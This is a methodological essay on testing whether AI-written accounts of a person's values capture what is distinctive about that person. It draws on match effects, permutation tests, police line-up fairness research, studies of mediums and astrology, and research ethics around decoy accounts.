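Subjects give their own accounts 5.67 on average and other people's 4.67, so the average rating gap is one point. But the rows show that A is generous and C is strict, and the columns show that everyone likes A's account while C's is unpopular. The match effect removes both influences:

match effect = own rating − subject's mean − account's mean + grand mean

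The formula adds back the grand mean (5 here) because it has subtracted the overall level of the ratings twice. For A the sum is 7 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 0. Her 7 is the highest rating in the table, but it is exactly what one would expect from a generous rater reading a popular account. For B the sum is 6 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 1, and for C it is 4 − 4 − 4 + 5 = 1. C gave her own account only a 4, but one would expect a strict rater reading an unpopular account to give it a 3.

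The other measures treat these people quite differently.

| Subject | Rating gap | Account she would pick | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | Her own | 0 |
| B | 1.5 | A tie between A's and her own | 1 |
| C | 0 | A's | 1 |

By the rating gap or the forced choice, A recognises herself and C doesn't. The match effect gives the opposite result. Which result is right depends on why people like A's account. If they like it because it is better written, the match effect is right. If they like it because it describes values that A, B and C all hold, it may be true of A, but the match effect doesn't show this because it measures only what sets a person apart.

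The crossed design adds little to the result for the group as a whole. The average match effect is 0.67 and the average gap is 1. With *n* subjects, the average match effect is always (*n* − 1)/*n* times the average gap, because each subject's rating of their own account also counts towards the means that the formula subtracts. With 20 subjects, the two averages are almost identical. The crossed design is worth the extra reading when the researcher wants to know about individuals or see which accounts appeal to everyone.

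Psychologists who study how people judge one another have long used the same arithmetic. Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, divides a fan's opinion of Beyoncé's talent into how talented the fan finds singers in general, how talented fans in general find Beyoncé, and the remainder, which is the fan's unique view of her. Kenny calls this remainder the relationship effect. The match effect is the relationship effect when the person judging is also the person described.

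Kenny also shows what goes wrong when researchers remove only one of the other parts. Suppose they want to know whether Kim overrates her own intelligence. They could compare her rating of herself with her ratings of other people, which is the ordinary rating gap, or with other people's ratings of her. Virginia Kwan and colleagues argued in 2004 that a proper measure has to do both, because each comparison removes only one of the two parts that need removing.

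The best-known recent use of a crossed design is a test of mediums, people who claim to speak with the dead. Jarrett (2005), in *Testing mediums*, reports that Ciarán O'Keeffe and Richard Wiseman had five mediums each give a reading for each of five volunteers, whom the mediums never met. The volunteers then rated how well every statement from all 25 readings applied to them, without knowing which were meant for them. With one exception, the statements in a reading tended to get lower ratings from the person they were meant for than from the others. The statements that did well with everybody were mostly general, such as "Yes, a relative. Is it a man?" O'Keeffe and Wiseman (2005), in *Testing alleged mediumship*, suggest using the method to test similar claims in clinical, occupational and forensic work, and an account of someone's values is much the same kind of claim.

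### Resembling the average person and resembling this one

Some AI systems produce a chart with a score for each value, which a researcher can correlate with the subject's answers to a questionnaire. A high correlation doesn't show that the chart captures what is particular to that subject, because people's values are alike in many ways and a chart of the average person will correlate well with almost anyone's answers.

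Suppose the questionnaire scores five values from 0 to 10, and Nora and Tomas answer as follows.

| Value | Average person | Nora | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to you | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Achievement | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Security | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tradition | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Power over others | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The average profile correlates 0.89 with both Nora's and Tomas's, so a system that gave everyone this same average chart would look excellent. Nora's and Tomas's profiles also correlate 0.60 with each other, even though wherever Nora's is above the average, Tomas's is below it by the same amount, and vice versa. If the researcher subtracts the average from both profiles before correlating them, the result is −1.

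In *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, Furr (2008) treats this overlap as a problem for any study that compares profiles. He separates a profile's normativeness, or how closely it resembles the average person's, from its distinctiveness, or how it departs from that average.

The correction can make a noticeable difference in real data. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* compared what people wanted in a partner with what the same people wanted 13 years later. The two profiles correlated 0.73, but part of that came from preferences that most people share. Removing the average profile lowered the correlation to 0.53. People's particular tastes were still fairly stable, though less so than they appeared before the correction.

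Removing the average may also remove much of the influence of flattery, since most people claim the admirable values. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* cites work by Borkenau and Zaltauskas in which self-enhancement and the wish to look good had very little influence on whether people agreed with observers about what was distinctive in themselves.

The researcher also has to decide whose average to remove. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* points out that men's and women's interests differ so much that the profiles of two randomly paired people should correlate positively if they are the same sex and negatively if they are not. A system could exploit differences like these by inferring from the interview that Nora is a middle-aged woman and describing the values typical of middle-aged women. That chart would differ from the average for the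 whole sample, and Nora might well prefer it to one written for a young man. To find out whether the chart captures anything more about her, the researcher should use other middle-aged women for both the average and the decoys.

Furr was refining an older analysis. Psychologists in the early 1950s measured people's insight into others by asking them to predict how somebody would fill in a questionnaire, and then counting the errors. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that became a much-cited article the next year, showed that such a score mixes four abilities. Here they are with an AI system as the judge and its charts of people's values as the predictions:

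- Elevation is whether the system's scores are about as high overall as the ones people give themselves.
- Differential elevation is whether it can tell which people give high scores to everything.
- Stereotype accuracy is whether it knows which values most people rate highly and which they don't.
- Differential accuracy is whether it can tell who rates a particular value higher than other people do, after allowing for their general level.

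Only differential accuracy shows that the system has detected that Nora cares more about tradition than most people. In Cronbach's illustration, eight candidates for an interviewing job predicted one another's answers. Their predictions of which answers were generally popular correlated about 0.7 with the truth, but their predictions of how individuals differed mostly had low correlations. He warned against generalising from eight people, but a language model could easily show the same pattern, since its training data covers a great deal about people in general and it has had only an hour with Nora.

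Cronbach also worked out when tailoring predictions to individuals makes them less accurate. Suppose people's true scores on one value have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. If a system's predictions have the right average, a standard deviation of *s* and a correlation of *r* with the truth, their average squared error is 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*. A system that gives everyone the average score has *s* = 0 and an error of 1. A system with some insight into individuals (*r* = 0.4) that spreads its predictions as widely as people really differ (*s* = 1) does worse, with an error of 1.2. Its error would be lowest, at 0.84, if it shrank its predictions to *s* = 0.4.

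A vivid account of someone's values can therefore contain real information about her and still be less accurate overall than a bland one. This may partly explain why Harris and Greene's students rated a generic text as more accurate than their real results. It is also another reason to use swapped accounts, which are as vivid as the real one and make equally risky claims. Builders who make a system's accounts more specific may see approval fall while recognition improves. Similarly, *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* uses a model of Kenny's to predict that people who try hard to be accurate will judge what is unique about another person more accurately, but what that person shares with the average person less accurately.

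Jeremy Biesanz's social accuracy model (2010) estimates normative and distinctive accuracy together. In a simplified version for value charts, the researcher predicts the system's score for each value from the average person's score and the subject's difference from that average. The weight on the average measures normative accuracy, and the weight on the difference measures distinctive accuracy. If the system gives Nora scores of 9.5, 6, 5, 4 and 0.5, exactly halfway between the average person's scores and her own, the weights are 1 and 0.5. A generic chart gets 1 and 0. Plain correlations with Nora's answers hardly separate the two charts, at 0.98 for the first and 0.89 for the generic one, even though the first captures half of what makes her different and the generic one captures none of it.

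These methods need numerical scores from both the account and the questionnaire, and they treat the questionnaire answers as correct. The crossed design makes a similar correction for written accounts, using subjects' ratings. A text that would suit the average person gets a high mean rating across all subjects, and the match effect subtracts that mean.

### Shared accounts and the permutation test

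The figure of nine correct picks out of 20 depends on the subjects' choices being independent. They usually aren't if the decoys are other subjects' accounts, because several subjects then choose from the same pool.

Suppose four subjects each try to pick their own account from the same set of four, one about each of them, and none recognises their own. If they all choose the best-written account, exactly one of them is right. If they choose four different accounts, the probability that all four are right is 1 in 24, because there are 24 ways to match four people with four accounts. If they guessed independently, it would be 1 in 256. The average number of correct picks is one in all three cases, but a high number of correct picks can be much more or much less likely than the binomial calculation assumes.

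O'Keeffe describes a study in which Susan Blackmore read tarot cards for people who knew one another. The statistical test treated their ratings as independent, but acquaintances share knowledge and tastes. These can match the readings by accident and create an apparent excess of hits, a problem parapsychologists call the stacking effect.

A permutation test avoids the problem by leaving the subjects' responses unchanged and reshuffling which account belongs to whom. If subjects don't recognise their own accounts, the true pairing should do no better than an arbitrary one. In the table of three subjects, the ratings of own accounts add up to 7 + 6 + 4 = 17. There are five other ways to give each subject one account, and their totals are 16, 16, 14, 14 and 13. The true pairing has the highest total, but this would happen by chance one time in six, so the *p*-value is 1/6, or 17%, which is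 the lowest possible with three subjects.

Every pairing uses one rating from each subject and one for each account, so A's generosity as a rater and her account's popularity add the same amount to all six totals. Neither can make the true pairing look better than the rest. The test is also valid when the subjects are friends, as long as nothing except the content of the accounts connects them with their own.

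The smallest possible *p*-value falls quickly as subjects are added. It is 1/24 (4.2%) with four subjects and 1/120 (0.8%) with five, the number in the mediumship study. Twenty subjects have about 2.4 quintillion possible pairings, too many to check individually, so a computer draws perhaps 10,000 at random. *Revisiting facial resemblance in couples* applies the same reasoning in ordinary psychology. It treats the real couples in its sample as one of many possible pairings of faces and tests whether they are more alike in age or attractiveness than re-paired strangers.

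Few people will read 20 accounts carefully, and many would object to that many strangers reading theirs. A researcher with 20 subjects can instead divide them into four groups of five. Each subject rates the five accounts from her group and picks the one that fits her best. The researcher reshuffles accounts only within groups, which still leaves 120⁴, or about 207 million, ways to match accounts to subjects. The same test works for the ratings and the picks.

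Claims within a single account are not independent. O'Keeffe describes how the psychical researcher James Hyslop, in 1919, turned statements by the medium Leonora Piper into 105 questions and sent them to 1,500 people. From the 420 replies he estimated how often each statement would be true of somebody by chance, then multiplied these probabilities and got a tiny result. But a married person is also more likely to have children, so two hits on those subjects are hardly more surprising than one. Ten claims about Nora overlap in the same way, because someone who puts family before career probably puts it before money too. Repeated judgments by one person are not independent either. The 600 evaluations in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* came from 20 people, 30 from each, and a test that treated them as 600 separate observations would greatly overstate the evidence. It is safer to compute one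 result per subject and reshuffle whole accounts.

### What an average hides

An average match effect of 0.5 could mean that all 20 subjects recognise themselves a little. It could also mean that ten have a match effect of 2 and the other ten have −1, so that half the subjects prefer other people's accounts to their own. Either result might pass a permutation test. The difference matters to anyone planning to let an AI system act on these accounts, because in the second case the system would be acting on wrong descriptions of half its users.

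Researchers should publish the whole distribution of match effects, but they shouldn't assume that each subject's figure is reliable, because it comes from a single rating of the subject's own account and such ratings are unstable. Kenny reports that in three studies of first impressions, in which people had interacted for ten minutes at most, the relationship effect had an average stability of only 0.27, where 1 would be perfect. Judgments of a page about oneself may well be more stable, since the task is different. Still, some of the spread among subjects will be noise, and a researcher who sorts them into those who recognised themselves and those who didn't will misclassify many.

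One choice per subject isn't enough to show whether some subjects recognise their accounts better than others. A 50% success rate in line-ups of four could mean that a third of the subjects always recognise their account and the rest guess, or that every subject has an even chance of getting it right. Giving each subject a second line-up can distinguish these cases. In the first case, subjects who were right the first time will be right again 75% of the time, and those who were wrong will be right 25% of the time. In the second, both groups will be right 50% of the time. The second line-up needs new decoys and a new account of the subject, perhaps written from a different part of the interview, because otherwise she may remember what she picked before.

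A subject who fails both times may have been unlucky, or the system may have misread her. The account may also be right, and she may not know herself well enough to see it. Or she may be hard to describe. In Biesanz's model, some people are easier than others for everyone to judge accurately, and a reserved subject who gave short answers would be difficult for any interviewer. Comparing subjects who fail with those who pass on interview length, age and first language will sometimes reveal a pattern. If most of those who fail were interviewed in their second language, the builders have found a fault in the system that a good average score would have hidden.

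## Making real accounts and decoys a fair match

Real accounts and decoys are not fairly matched if a subject can pick out her own account without judging whether it describes her values. The obvious way to do this is by recognizing events or phrases she remembers, but there are several others.

### Cues that reveal the real account

| Cue | How it could lead Nora to her own account | Could a stranger use it? |
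|---|---|---|
| Names, places and events | Only one account mentions an elderly father | Only a stranger who knows something about her |
| Her own phrases | The account repeats an expression she used in the interview | Only a stranger who has heard or read her |
| Length | The real account fills a page and the decoys half a page | Yes |
| Detail | The real account makes exact claims and the decoys vague ones | Yes |
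| Register | The real account is chatty and the decoys are formal | Yes |
| Favourability | The real account is kinder than the decoys | Yes |
| Order | The real account always comes first | Only after seeing several sets |
| The experimenter's behaviour | The experimenter looks up when Nora reaches the right page | Not from the texts |

Events from Nora's life and her own phrases are the hardest cues to deal with, because she is the only person the researcher can rely on to notice them. Cues can also bias Nora against the real account. If the decoys are warmer or better written, she may reject a page that describes her well, and the researcher will blame the system for a fault in the test.

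### How police researchers test a line-up

In a police line-up, a witness looks for the culprit among a suspect and several fillers, who are people the police know to be innocent. The witness may pick a suspect because he stands out, whether or not he is guilty. Malpass, Tredoux and McQuiston-Surrett, in *Lineup Construction and Lineup Fairness*, describe a 1963 South African case in which a witness had reported three Indian robbers. The police lined up three Indian suspects with three white fillers. The court dismissed the identification because the three suspects were the only people the witness could have picked.

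Doob and Kirshenbaum (1973) devised a test for less obvious cases. A Canadian witness had picked a man from a line-up of twelve, although she had been able to tell the police only that the culprit was attractive. Doob and Kirshenbaum asked 20 people to rate the looks of everyone in the line-up, and they rated the suspect well above the others. The researchers then showed a photograph of the line-up, with the witness's description, to about 20 other people who had not seen the crime. More than half picked the suspect, compared with the one in twelve or so expected from guessing. The witness might therefore have remembered only that the culprit was good-looking.

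Police researchers call the people who take this test mock witnesses. The stranger test applies the same reasoning to value accounts by asking readers who don't know the subject to pick out her real account. If they succeed, they must be using something other than knowledge of her values, and the subject could use it too.

Suppose 100 strangers each try to pick Nora's real account out of five. The real account gets 32 votes, two of the decoys get 33 and 31, and the last two get 2 each. The first of the test's two figures is the share of strangers who chose the real account, which is 32% when guessing would give 20%. The real account beat guessing because hardly anyone believed two of the decoys, and it did only about as well as the other two.

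The second figure, the effective size, shows how many of the accounts are serious candidates. Malpass (1981), in *Effective Size and Defendant Bias in Eyewitness Identification Lineups*, calculates it from the missing votes. Each of Nora's five accounts should attract 20 votes. The two weak decoys each fall 18 short, so 36 votes are missing, or 1.8 accounts' worth, and the effective size is 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. (If an account gets no votes at all, Malpass removes it first and recalculates how many votes the others should get.) Tredoux later proposed a formula that makes it easier to calculate margins of error:

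effective size = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²)

Here each *p* is the share of strangers who chose a particular one of the *k* accounts. Five equal shares give an effective size of 5, and the votes for Nora's accounts again give 3.2.

A small effective size can invalidate a significance test. If 20 subjects each guess among five accounts, they will get eight or more right in total only 3% of the time, so eight correct picks would normally count as significant. But if each set contains two decoys that nobody believes, the subjects are effectively guessing among three accounts, and they will get eight or more right 34% of the time.

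Malpass suggested, on intuitive grounds, that the effective size should be at least 80% of the number of people in the line-up, which would mean four for a set of five. Tredoux (1999), in *Statistical Considerations when Determining Measures of Lineup Size and Lineup Bias*, objects that under any such threshold a negligible difference can decide whether a line-up counts as fair. He also shows that small tests are imprecise. In his example, 8 of 21 mock witnesses (38%) pick the suspect from a line-up of six, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 59%, so the true rate could be close to chance. A set of accounts can therefore pass the stranger test just because the researcher recruited too few strangers. With 100 strangers and a chance rate of 20%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a serious fault.

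People who try to build fair line-ups often fail. Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of bias in police lineups*, examined 365 real police line-ups from eight American cities and found that 41% were significantly biased towards the suspect, even though the police knew that researchers were collecting them. In one group of 190 line-ups, mock witnesses picked the suspect 21% of the time on average, not significantly different from the 17% expected by chance, but a third of these line-ups were biased towards the suspect and about a quarter were biased away from him. Because opposite biases can cancel out in an average, researchers who study value accounts should test each subject's set of real and decoy accounts separately.

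Pooling the results is even worse with swapped accounts, because it makes the stranger test impossible to fail. If five subjects share the same five accounts and every stranger picks the one that looks most genuine, the strangers will be right for exactly one subject in five, the rate expected by chance. To find a leak, the researcher has to tell the strangers something about each subject, as mock witnesses are usually given the witness's description of the culprit.

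How much mock witnesses are told makes a large difference. Steblay and Wells took 20 of their most biased line-ups and gave mock witnesses either the full description or only the culprit's race and sex. Mock witnesses picked the suspect 46% of the time with the full description and 18% of the time with only race and sex. Even with only race and sex, they picked the suspect more often than chance in five of the 20 line-ups, and in four of those the reason was hard to see. This is a good reason to run the test rather than rely on a careful look at the texts.

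For Nora's set, the strangers could learn her age, job and hobbies, and read a few lines of her talking about something neutral, such as her commute. They shouldn't hear about the promotion, because they could reasonably infer her values from it. If the strangers can pick out her account from her age and job alone, the researcher should choose decoys from people of a similar age and job.

The stranger test can also be too strict, because strangers are looking for the odd one out and subjects may not be. Menne, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*, studied a cue that arises in Germany, where the law requires police to alter fillers' photographs so that nobody can recognise them. The alterations can leave blurring or double edges, so the suspect's photograph may be the only clean one. In a test with 753 mock witnesses, line-ups with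 altered fillers were significantly less fair. The researchers then ran experiments in which participants had to identify a culprit from memory. The altered photographs biased their choices when the instructions discouraged them from rejecting the whole line-up and warned that one photograph might stand out. The bias disappeared when the researchers removed both instructions.

Researchers disagree about how well mock witnesses predict what real ones will do. In a meta-analysis, *Validity of mock-witness measures for assessing lineup fairness*, Lee, Mansour and Penrod (2022) found that mock-witness measures have predictive value, particularly when the culprit is not in the line-up. But when Lee, Mansour and Penrod (2025) compared several kinds of measure on 40 staged crimes and their line-ups in *How to measure lineup fairness*, only measures based on actual witnesses' choices predicted performance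 reliably. It seems best to use the stranger test to find faults. After the study, researchers can also ask subjects why they chose as they did, since an answer such as "it mentioned my dad" reveals a leak that the strangers missed.

### Tests of mediums

Tests of mediums are closer to tests of value accounts, because the judges are reading about themselves. They also show that small leaks of information can greatly affect the results. In experiments by Gary Schwartz and his associates, one sitter (the person a reading is for) rated 82% of the mediums' statements as "definitely correct". Wiseman and O'Keeffe (2001) objected that the studies left room for biased judging and used an inappropriate control group. According to a review published by the Center for Inquiry (2003), Schwartz acknowledged that only the last study in his series was truly double-blind, meaning that neither the participants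 nor the experimenters knew the crucial facts.

O'Keeffe and Wiseman tried to remove such clues in their crossed study of mediums. The mediums gave their hour-long readings in a separate room, and the sitters judged transcripts, so nobody could learn anything from a face or a tone of voice. Jarrett explains that every sitter received one reading a day for five days, so a medium's mention of a Tuesday couldn't show whose reading it was. Under these conditions, sitters did not favour the readings meant for them.

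Julie Beischel and colleagues got the opposite result in *Anomalous information reception by research mediums under blinded conditions II* (2015). Twenty mediums gave 86 readings by telephone. For 31 of these, Beischel et al. explain in a later paper, an experimenter who was also blinded stood in for the absent sitter. Sitters then scored two readings, one meant for them and one decoy, without knowing which was which. They gave their own readings higher overall scores, by a little over half a standard deviation (58 sitters' scores, *p* = .001). They also chose the right reading more often than chance (*p* = .01), which implies about 38 or 39 correct choices out of 58. The researchers concluded that they had eliminated rater bias, cueing by experimenters and fraud, and that a "non-local source" was the most likely explanation.

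Few scientists accept that explanation. They would suspect an undetected cue, a lucky sample or selective reporting before they concluded that the mediums had contacted the dead. Even Rock and Storm (2015), who count such results as evidence for mediums, say in *Testing Telepathy in the Medium/Proxy-Sitter Dyad* that these studies can't establish where the information comes from. Scientists would accept a value study with the same figures much more readily, because an AI system could plausibly learn something about a person's values in an hour. The researchers would then have less reason to look for a leak, although leaks would be just as likely.

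Paranormal Daily News, which supports mediums, objects that O'Keeffe and Wiseman's negative study left mediums alone in a room for more than five hours, held no trial runs and used sitters who were too similar in age and background. The first two complaints concern the mediums' performance, but the third concerns matching and has some merit even if mediums have no powers. Using similar sitters prevents a medium from succeeding by guessing someone's age, but it also makes an accurate reading for one sitter more likely to fit the others.

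According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Mental mediumship research*, Beischel holds that a proper test should blind the medium, the rater and the experimenter as fully as possible. A medium is supposed to have no ordinary information about the sitter. Researchers can't blind an AI system in this way, because it has to learn about the subject before it can describe her values. That includes details such as her father, her job and her favourite expressions, which researchers then have to remove from the account.

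### A procedure for value accounts

A researcher who has written or chosen the decoys can prepare them as follows.

1. Remove names, places, jobs, specific events and the subject's own phrases from every text.
2. Give all the texts, including the real account, to a writer who has not seen the interview and does not know which account is real. The writer puts them into one style, with the same length and number of claims.
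3. Ask a second person to list the claims in each text before and after the rewriting, and correct any that have changed.
4. Have outside readers rate how favourable each whole text is. Revise or replace decoys until they are about as favourable as the real account.
5. Run the stranger test on each set, revise the sets that fail and test them again with new strangers.
6. Have a computer put the texts in random order, present them and record the answers.
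7. Make sure that nobody who deals with subjects, or decides whose answers to exclude, knows which account is real.

Suppose the system originally wrote about Nora, "You let the promotion go so you could stay near your dad, and when your friend padded her expenses you told her it was theft." After the first two steps, the account might read, "You put your family before your career, and you would sooner tell a friend an unwelcome truth than keep the peace." The writer could be a language model in a new session without the transcript, although having one model write both the real accounts and the decoys creates other problems.

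The writer has to rewrite the real account too, because otherwise it would be the only one without signs of editing, like the suspect's photograph in the German line-ups. For near-miss accounts, rewriting each one separately would lose the wording they share with the real account, so the writer should rewrite the real account first and then make two copies. The writer reverses a priority in one copy and rewords the same sentence in the other without changing its meaning, so that both contain one edit in the same place.

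Real accounts and decoys need only be roughly equal in favourability. If outside readers rate them on a 7-point scale, a half-point difference in one subject's set will do little harm, provided the real accounts are not consistently more favourable across the study.

Blinding matters after the subject has answered as well as before. Steblay and Wells cite experiments and actual cases in which officers who knew which person was the suspect recorded the witness's choice when it was the suspect, but often didn't when it was a filler. In a 2013 survey, 37% of American police agencies said they wrote no report on a line-up if the witness didn't identify the suspect. Similarly, an experimenter who knows that Nora picked the wrong account may decide that she looked tired and leave her out of the analysis. A few such exclusions can produce a statistically significant result even if the subjects were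 only guessing.

### What matching can cost

Removing events from an account can also remove the values they express. A careless writer might reduce Nora's quarrel with her friend to "you value honesty", which would fit almost anyone. Her story was particular to her because of what she gave up to be honest, so the writer needs to keep that sacrifice and drop the circumstances, as in "You would rather lose a friend than keep quiet about something dishonest."

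If a subject's religion shapes most of what he values, an account that leaves it out will misdescribe him, and one that includes it will be easy to spot among accounts of people who aren't religious. It is better to mention the religion and use accounts of other subjects of the same faith as decoys. Near-miss accounts also avoid the problem, since every version can mention the same faith and events.

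Researchers can check how much the editing has removed by running the stranger test in reverse. They give new readers the subject's transcript and ask them to find her account among the swapped ones. One group sees the original texts, and then another sees the edited texts. Both groups should be able to find her account, because the transcript contains the evidence for her values. If 90% find the original account but only 50% find the edited one, the editing has probably gone too far. The original may also have been easier to find because it quoted the transcript, so the researcher should look at which claims have become vague before restoring anything. Because the transcripts are private, subjects have to agree to this check in advance.

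The decoys can also be too close to the truth. If one of three decoys describes Nora as well as her own account does, she can only guess between the two, so her chance of being right is at most 50%. If all three do, it falls to 25%, the same as guessing among all four. Her failure would then not show that her account is poor, only that it also fits other people.

Malpass and colleagues point out that in police lineups, too, nobody could identify a culprit among his clones, however good their memory. They prefer to choose fillers who fit the witness's description and let them differ in other ways, because a witness who remembers the culprit can then use those differences. Researchers studying value accounts could likewise match the texts on everything in the table of cues and let the values differ. Two readers who don't know which account is real could count the claims on which each pair of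 accounts conflicts, and the researcher could require at least three conflicts out of ten. She should set this minimum before collecting any answers, because if she keeps replacing decoys until subjects succeed, she will end up with decoys that anyone could reject. Reporting success separately for close and distant decoys would also help.

### What to tell the subjects

The most open instruction would tell Nora, "One of these four pages is about you, and the other three are not." This is honest, but she may start looking for her own expressions or an awkward edit, as the participants in the German experiments seem to have done when they heard that one photograph might stand out. The results would then depend on both how well she detects fakes and how well she knows her values.

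Alternatively, the researcher could let Nora believe that all four pages come from her interview. She would then have no reason to look for a fake, and any increase in ratings from being told that a text is based on her data would apply to every page. But her ratings may cluster near the top of the scale, as ratings did in Snyder's horoscope experiment. She may also become suspicious if one page says she puts her family first and another says she puts her career first. And if any of the pages didn't come from her interview, the researcher has deceived her.

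A truthful instruction avoids most of these difficulties: "Some of these pages may describe other people. Please judge each one only by how well it describes what matters to you." The researcher then asks "which page describes your values most accurately?" rather than "which page is about you?", because Nora may answer the second question by using any cue she can find. For a near-miss test, the first sentence could say that some pages may contain deliberate changes. If the researcher is unsure how much the wording matters, a random half of the subjects can get the fuller warning. If subjects in that half find their own accounts much more often than those in the other half, some of them are probably using cues.

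Subjects should also be able to answer "none of them", which gives a fairer picture of a system whose accounts are all poor. In the German experiments, the bias from altered photographs was no longer significant once the instructions stopped discouraging people from rejecting the line-up. With this option, someone who guesses among four accounts but sometimes answers "none" will be right less than a quarter of the time. The permutation test still works because "none" counts as a miss however the researcher reshuffles the accounts.

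The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no effective honest alternative is feasible. Most studies of value accounts can use the truthful instruction, so telling subjects that a sham account is real would be hard to justify. The main exception is a study of the deception itself, such as one that measures how much approval rises when people believe a text came from their own data.

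Deception about values may also do more harm than deception about the length of a line. If an AI system interviews Nora for an hour and she then reads, in what appears to be its account of her, that she would rather keep the peace than tell the truth, she may wonder whether that is true. In a good debriefing, the researcher would show her which pages were decoys, explain how they were made and tell her that nobody believes they describe her. The researcher shouldn't present the real account as correct, because the study hasn't yet established whether it is. Nora should also be able to withdraw her answers once she knows about the deception.

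If the study uses swapped accounts, a subject such as Tomas has to agree beforehand that strangers may read an account of his values, and the debriefing shouldn't reveal that he was the person who would sooner go without than owe anyone a favour. If the subjects know one another, the researcher may want to delay debriefing until the last of them has finished, since anyone already debriefed could tell the others what to look for. The ethics code permits that delay, but not beyond the end of data collection.

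## Whether people can recognise a true account of themselves

Even perfectly matched accounts are useless if subjects don't know their own values well enough to choose among them. Most of the evidence on whether people know themselves this well concerns personality, and much of it comes from tests of astrology.

### Real profiles against generic and reversed ones

In 1955, the psychologist Norman Sundberg ran an early test of whether students could recognise interpretations of their own personalities. They filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire, and then chose between an interpretation of their own answers and a fake one. According to the usually quoted figures, 26 of the 44 students (59%) chose the fake. If all the students had been guessing, at least 26 would have chosen the fake about 15% of the time, so the result is no evidence that they could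 recognise the real one.

Sundberg also explained why fake accounts are hard to outperform. Dickson and Kelly quote his list of their ingredients, which includes double-headed statements such as "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times". Such a statement can hardly be wrong about anybody, whereas a real interpretation has to make specific claims that could be wrong.

Trif, Rus and colleagues (2022), in *How well do we know ourselves?*, had 146 students complete a 50-item personality questionnaire and then rate three descriptions of themselves, one real, one generic and one flattering. The students rated the false descriptions as more accurate than the real one, although the researchers had expected all three to seem equally accurate. They liked the flattering description best and the real one least. The students didn't have to pick one description, so there is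 no chance rate to compare with. But every student rated all three, so differences between groups can't explain the result, though they could in Poškus's experiment, where each student saw only one sheet.

Neither experiment shows that people lack self-knowledge. Cronbach showed that a generic text can be more accurate than a specific one because its claims are less likely to be wrong. In that case, a student who knew herself perfectly would be right to prefer the generic text. To test self-knowledge, researchers need decoys whose claims are as easy to get wrong as those in the real account.

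Reversed descriptions do take those risks, and people partly see through them. In *Your NEO summary*, students who got their real results rated them 5.04 out of 6 on average, and students who got reversed results rated them 4.31. Poškus found a larger difference. If one picked a student with a real sheet and another with a reversed sheet at random, the first would have given the higher rating about three times in four, counting ties as half. Some self-knowledge must lie behind that, because the sheets looked the same and used the same stock of sentences. (It could also be partly flattery, if the reversed sheets were less kind.)

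Computer programs wrote personality reports long before language models existed, and the psychologist Stephen Guastello tested several of them in this way. In a 1989 experiment by Guastello and colleagues, students rated real reports about 75% accurate and bogus ones about 58%. The students noticed a difference, but a researcher who had collected only ratings of the bogus reports might have thought the program worked fairly well.

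### Real profiles against other people's

The best result for self-knowledge comes from Wyman and Vyse's *Science versus the stars*, in which students could pick out their questionnaire summary but not their astrological one. Three weeks after the questionnaire, each student chose between their own summary and another student's. According to Neuroskeptic's *Psychology vs Astrology* (2012), 80% of the 52 students picked their own questionnaire summary, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That rate would result if 60% of the students always recognised their summary and the rest guessed.

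The students also chose which of the four texts described them best. They picked their own test summary 55% of the time, the other student's 10% and one of the two astrological summaries 35%. A student choosing blindly would pick an astrological summary half the time, so the 35% is less embarrassing for psychology than Neuroskeptic, a blogger on brain science, found it.

Neuroskeptic was also unimpressed by the 80%, because the students had supplied the answers themselves only weeks earlier. A commenter on the post noted that the decoys were random and that students at a small college may be much alike, so some of the 20% who chose wrongly may have been comparing two nearly identical summaries. Another commenter, Sanjay Srivastava, questioned whether people should be expected to recognise such summaries at all. The questionnaire combines answers into five broad traits, and people may not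 organise their ideas about themselves in the same way. Similarly, an account of Nora's values might be correct but use categories that mean little to her.

### Carlson's test of astrology

Shawn Carlson, a physicist at Berkeley, got a much worse result for self-recognition, and it has been more influential. *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983) was a preprint that appeared in revised form in *Nature* in 1985. It tested whether astrologers could describe someone's character from the time and place of birth. Twenty-eight astrologers agreed to take part, but some later dropped out. The rest wrote descriptions under fixed headings, such as relationships and career, and each subject then tried to pick their own from three descriptions.

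Carlson saw that a failure would be ambiguous, because the subjects might not know themselves. He therefore had them complete the California Personality Inventory (CPI), a respected test with 480 true-or-false questions, and try to pick their own results from a set of three.

Each subject also had a counterpart in a control group who saw the same three texts, none of which was written about the counterpart. If one text was simply more appealing, both would tend to choose it. This resembles the stranger test, except that these strangers chose the text they thought best described themselves. The table shows how often each group picked the subject's text; random guessing would give 33%.

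| Text | Subjects | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Astrologer's description | 28 of 83 (34%) | 42 of 94 (45%) |
| CPI profile | 25 of 56 (45%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

The astrologers had predicted that at least half the subjects would pick the right description, but only a third did. The control group, whose own descriptions were not among the options, picked the same texts more often, which Carlson attributed to chance. The subjects did not clearly succeed with their CPI profiles either. They got 25 right, but guessers would do at least that well about 5% of the time, and the control group chose the same profiles nearly as often.

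Carlson's data leave open the possibility that some subjects could recognise their own profiles, although later writers often report that they couldn't. Carlson had decided beforehand to count only results at least 2.5 standard deviations from chance, which for 56 subjects meant at least 28 correct choices. If a quarter of the subjects always recognised their profile and the rest guessed, half of all choices would be correct on average, and a study of this size would reach 28 only 55% of the time. Carlson calculated that the true success rate could be as high as 57%. The study was smaller than he had planned because many people moved away or lost interest.

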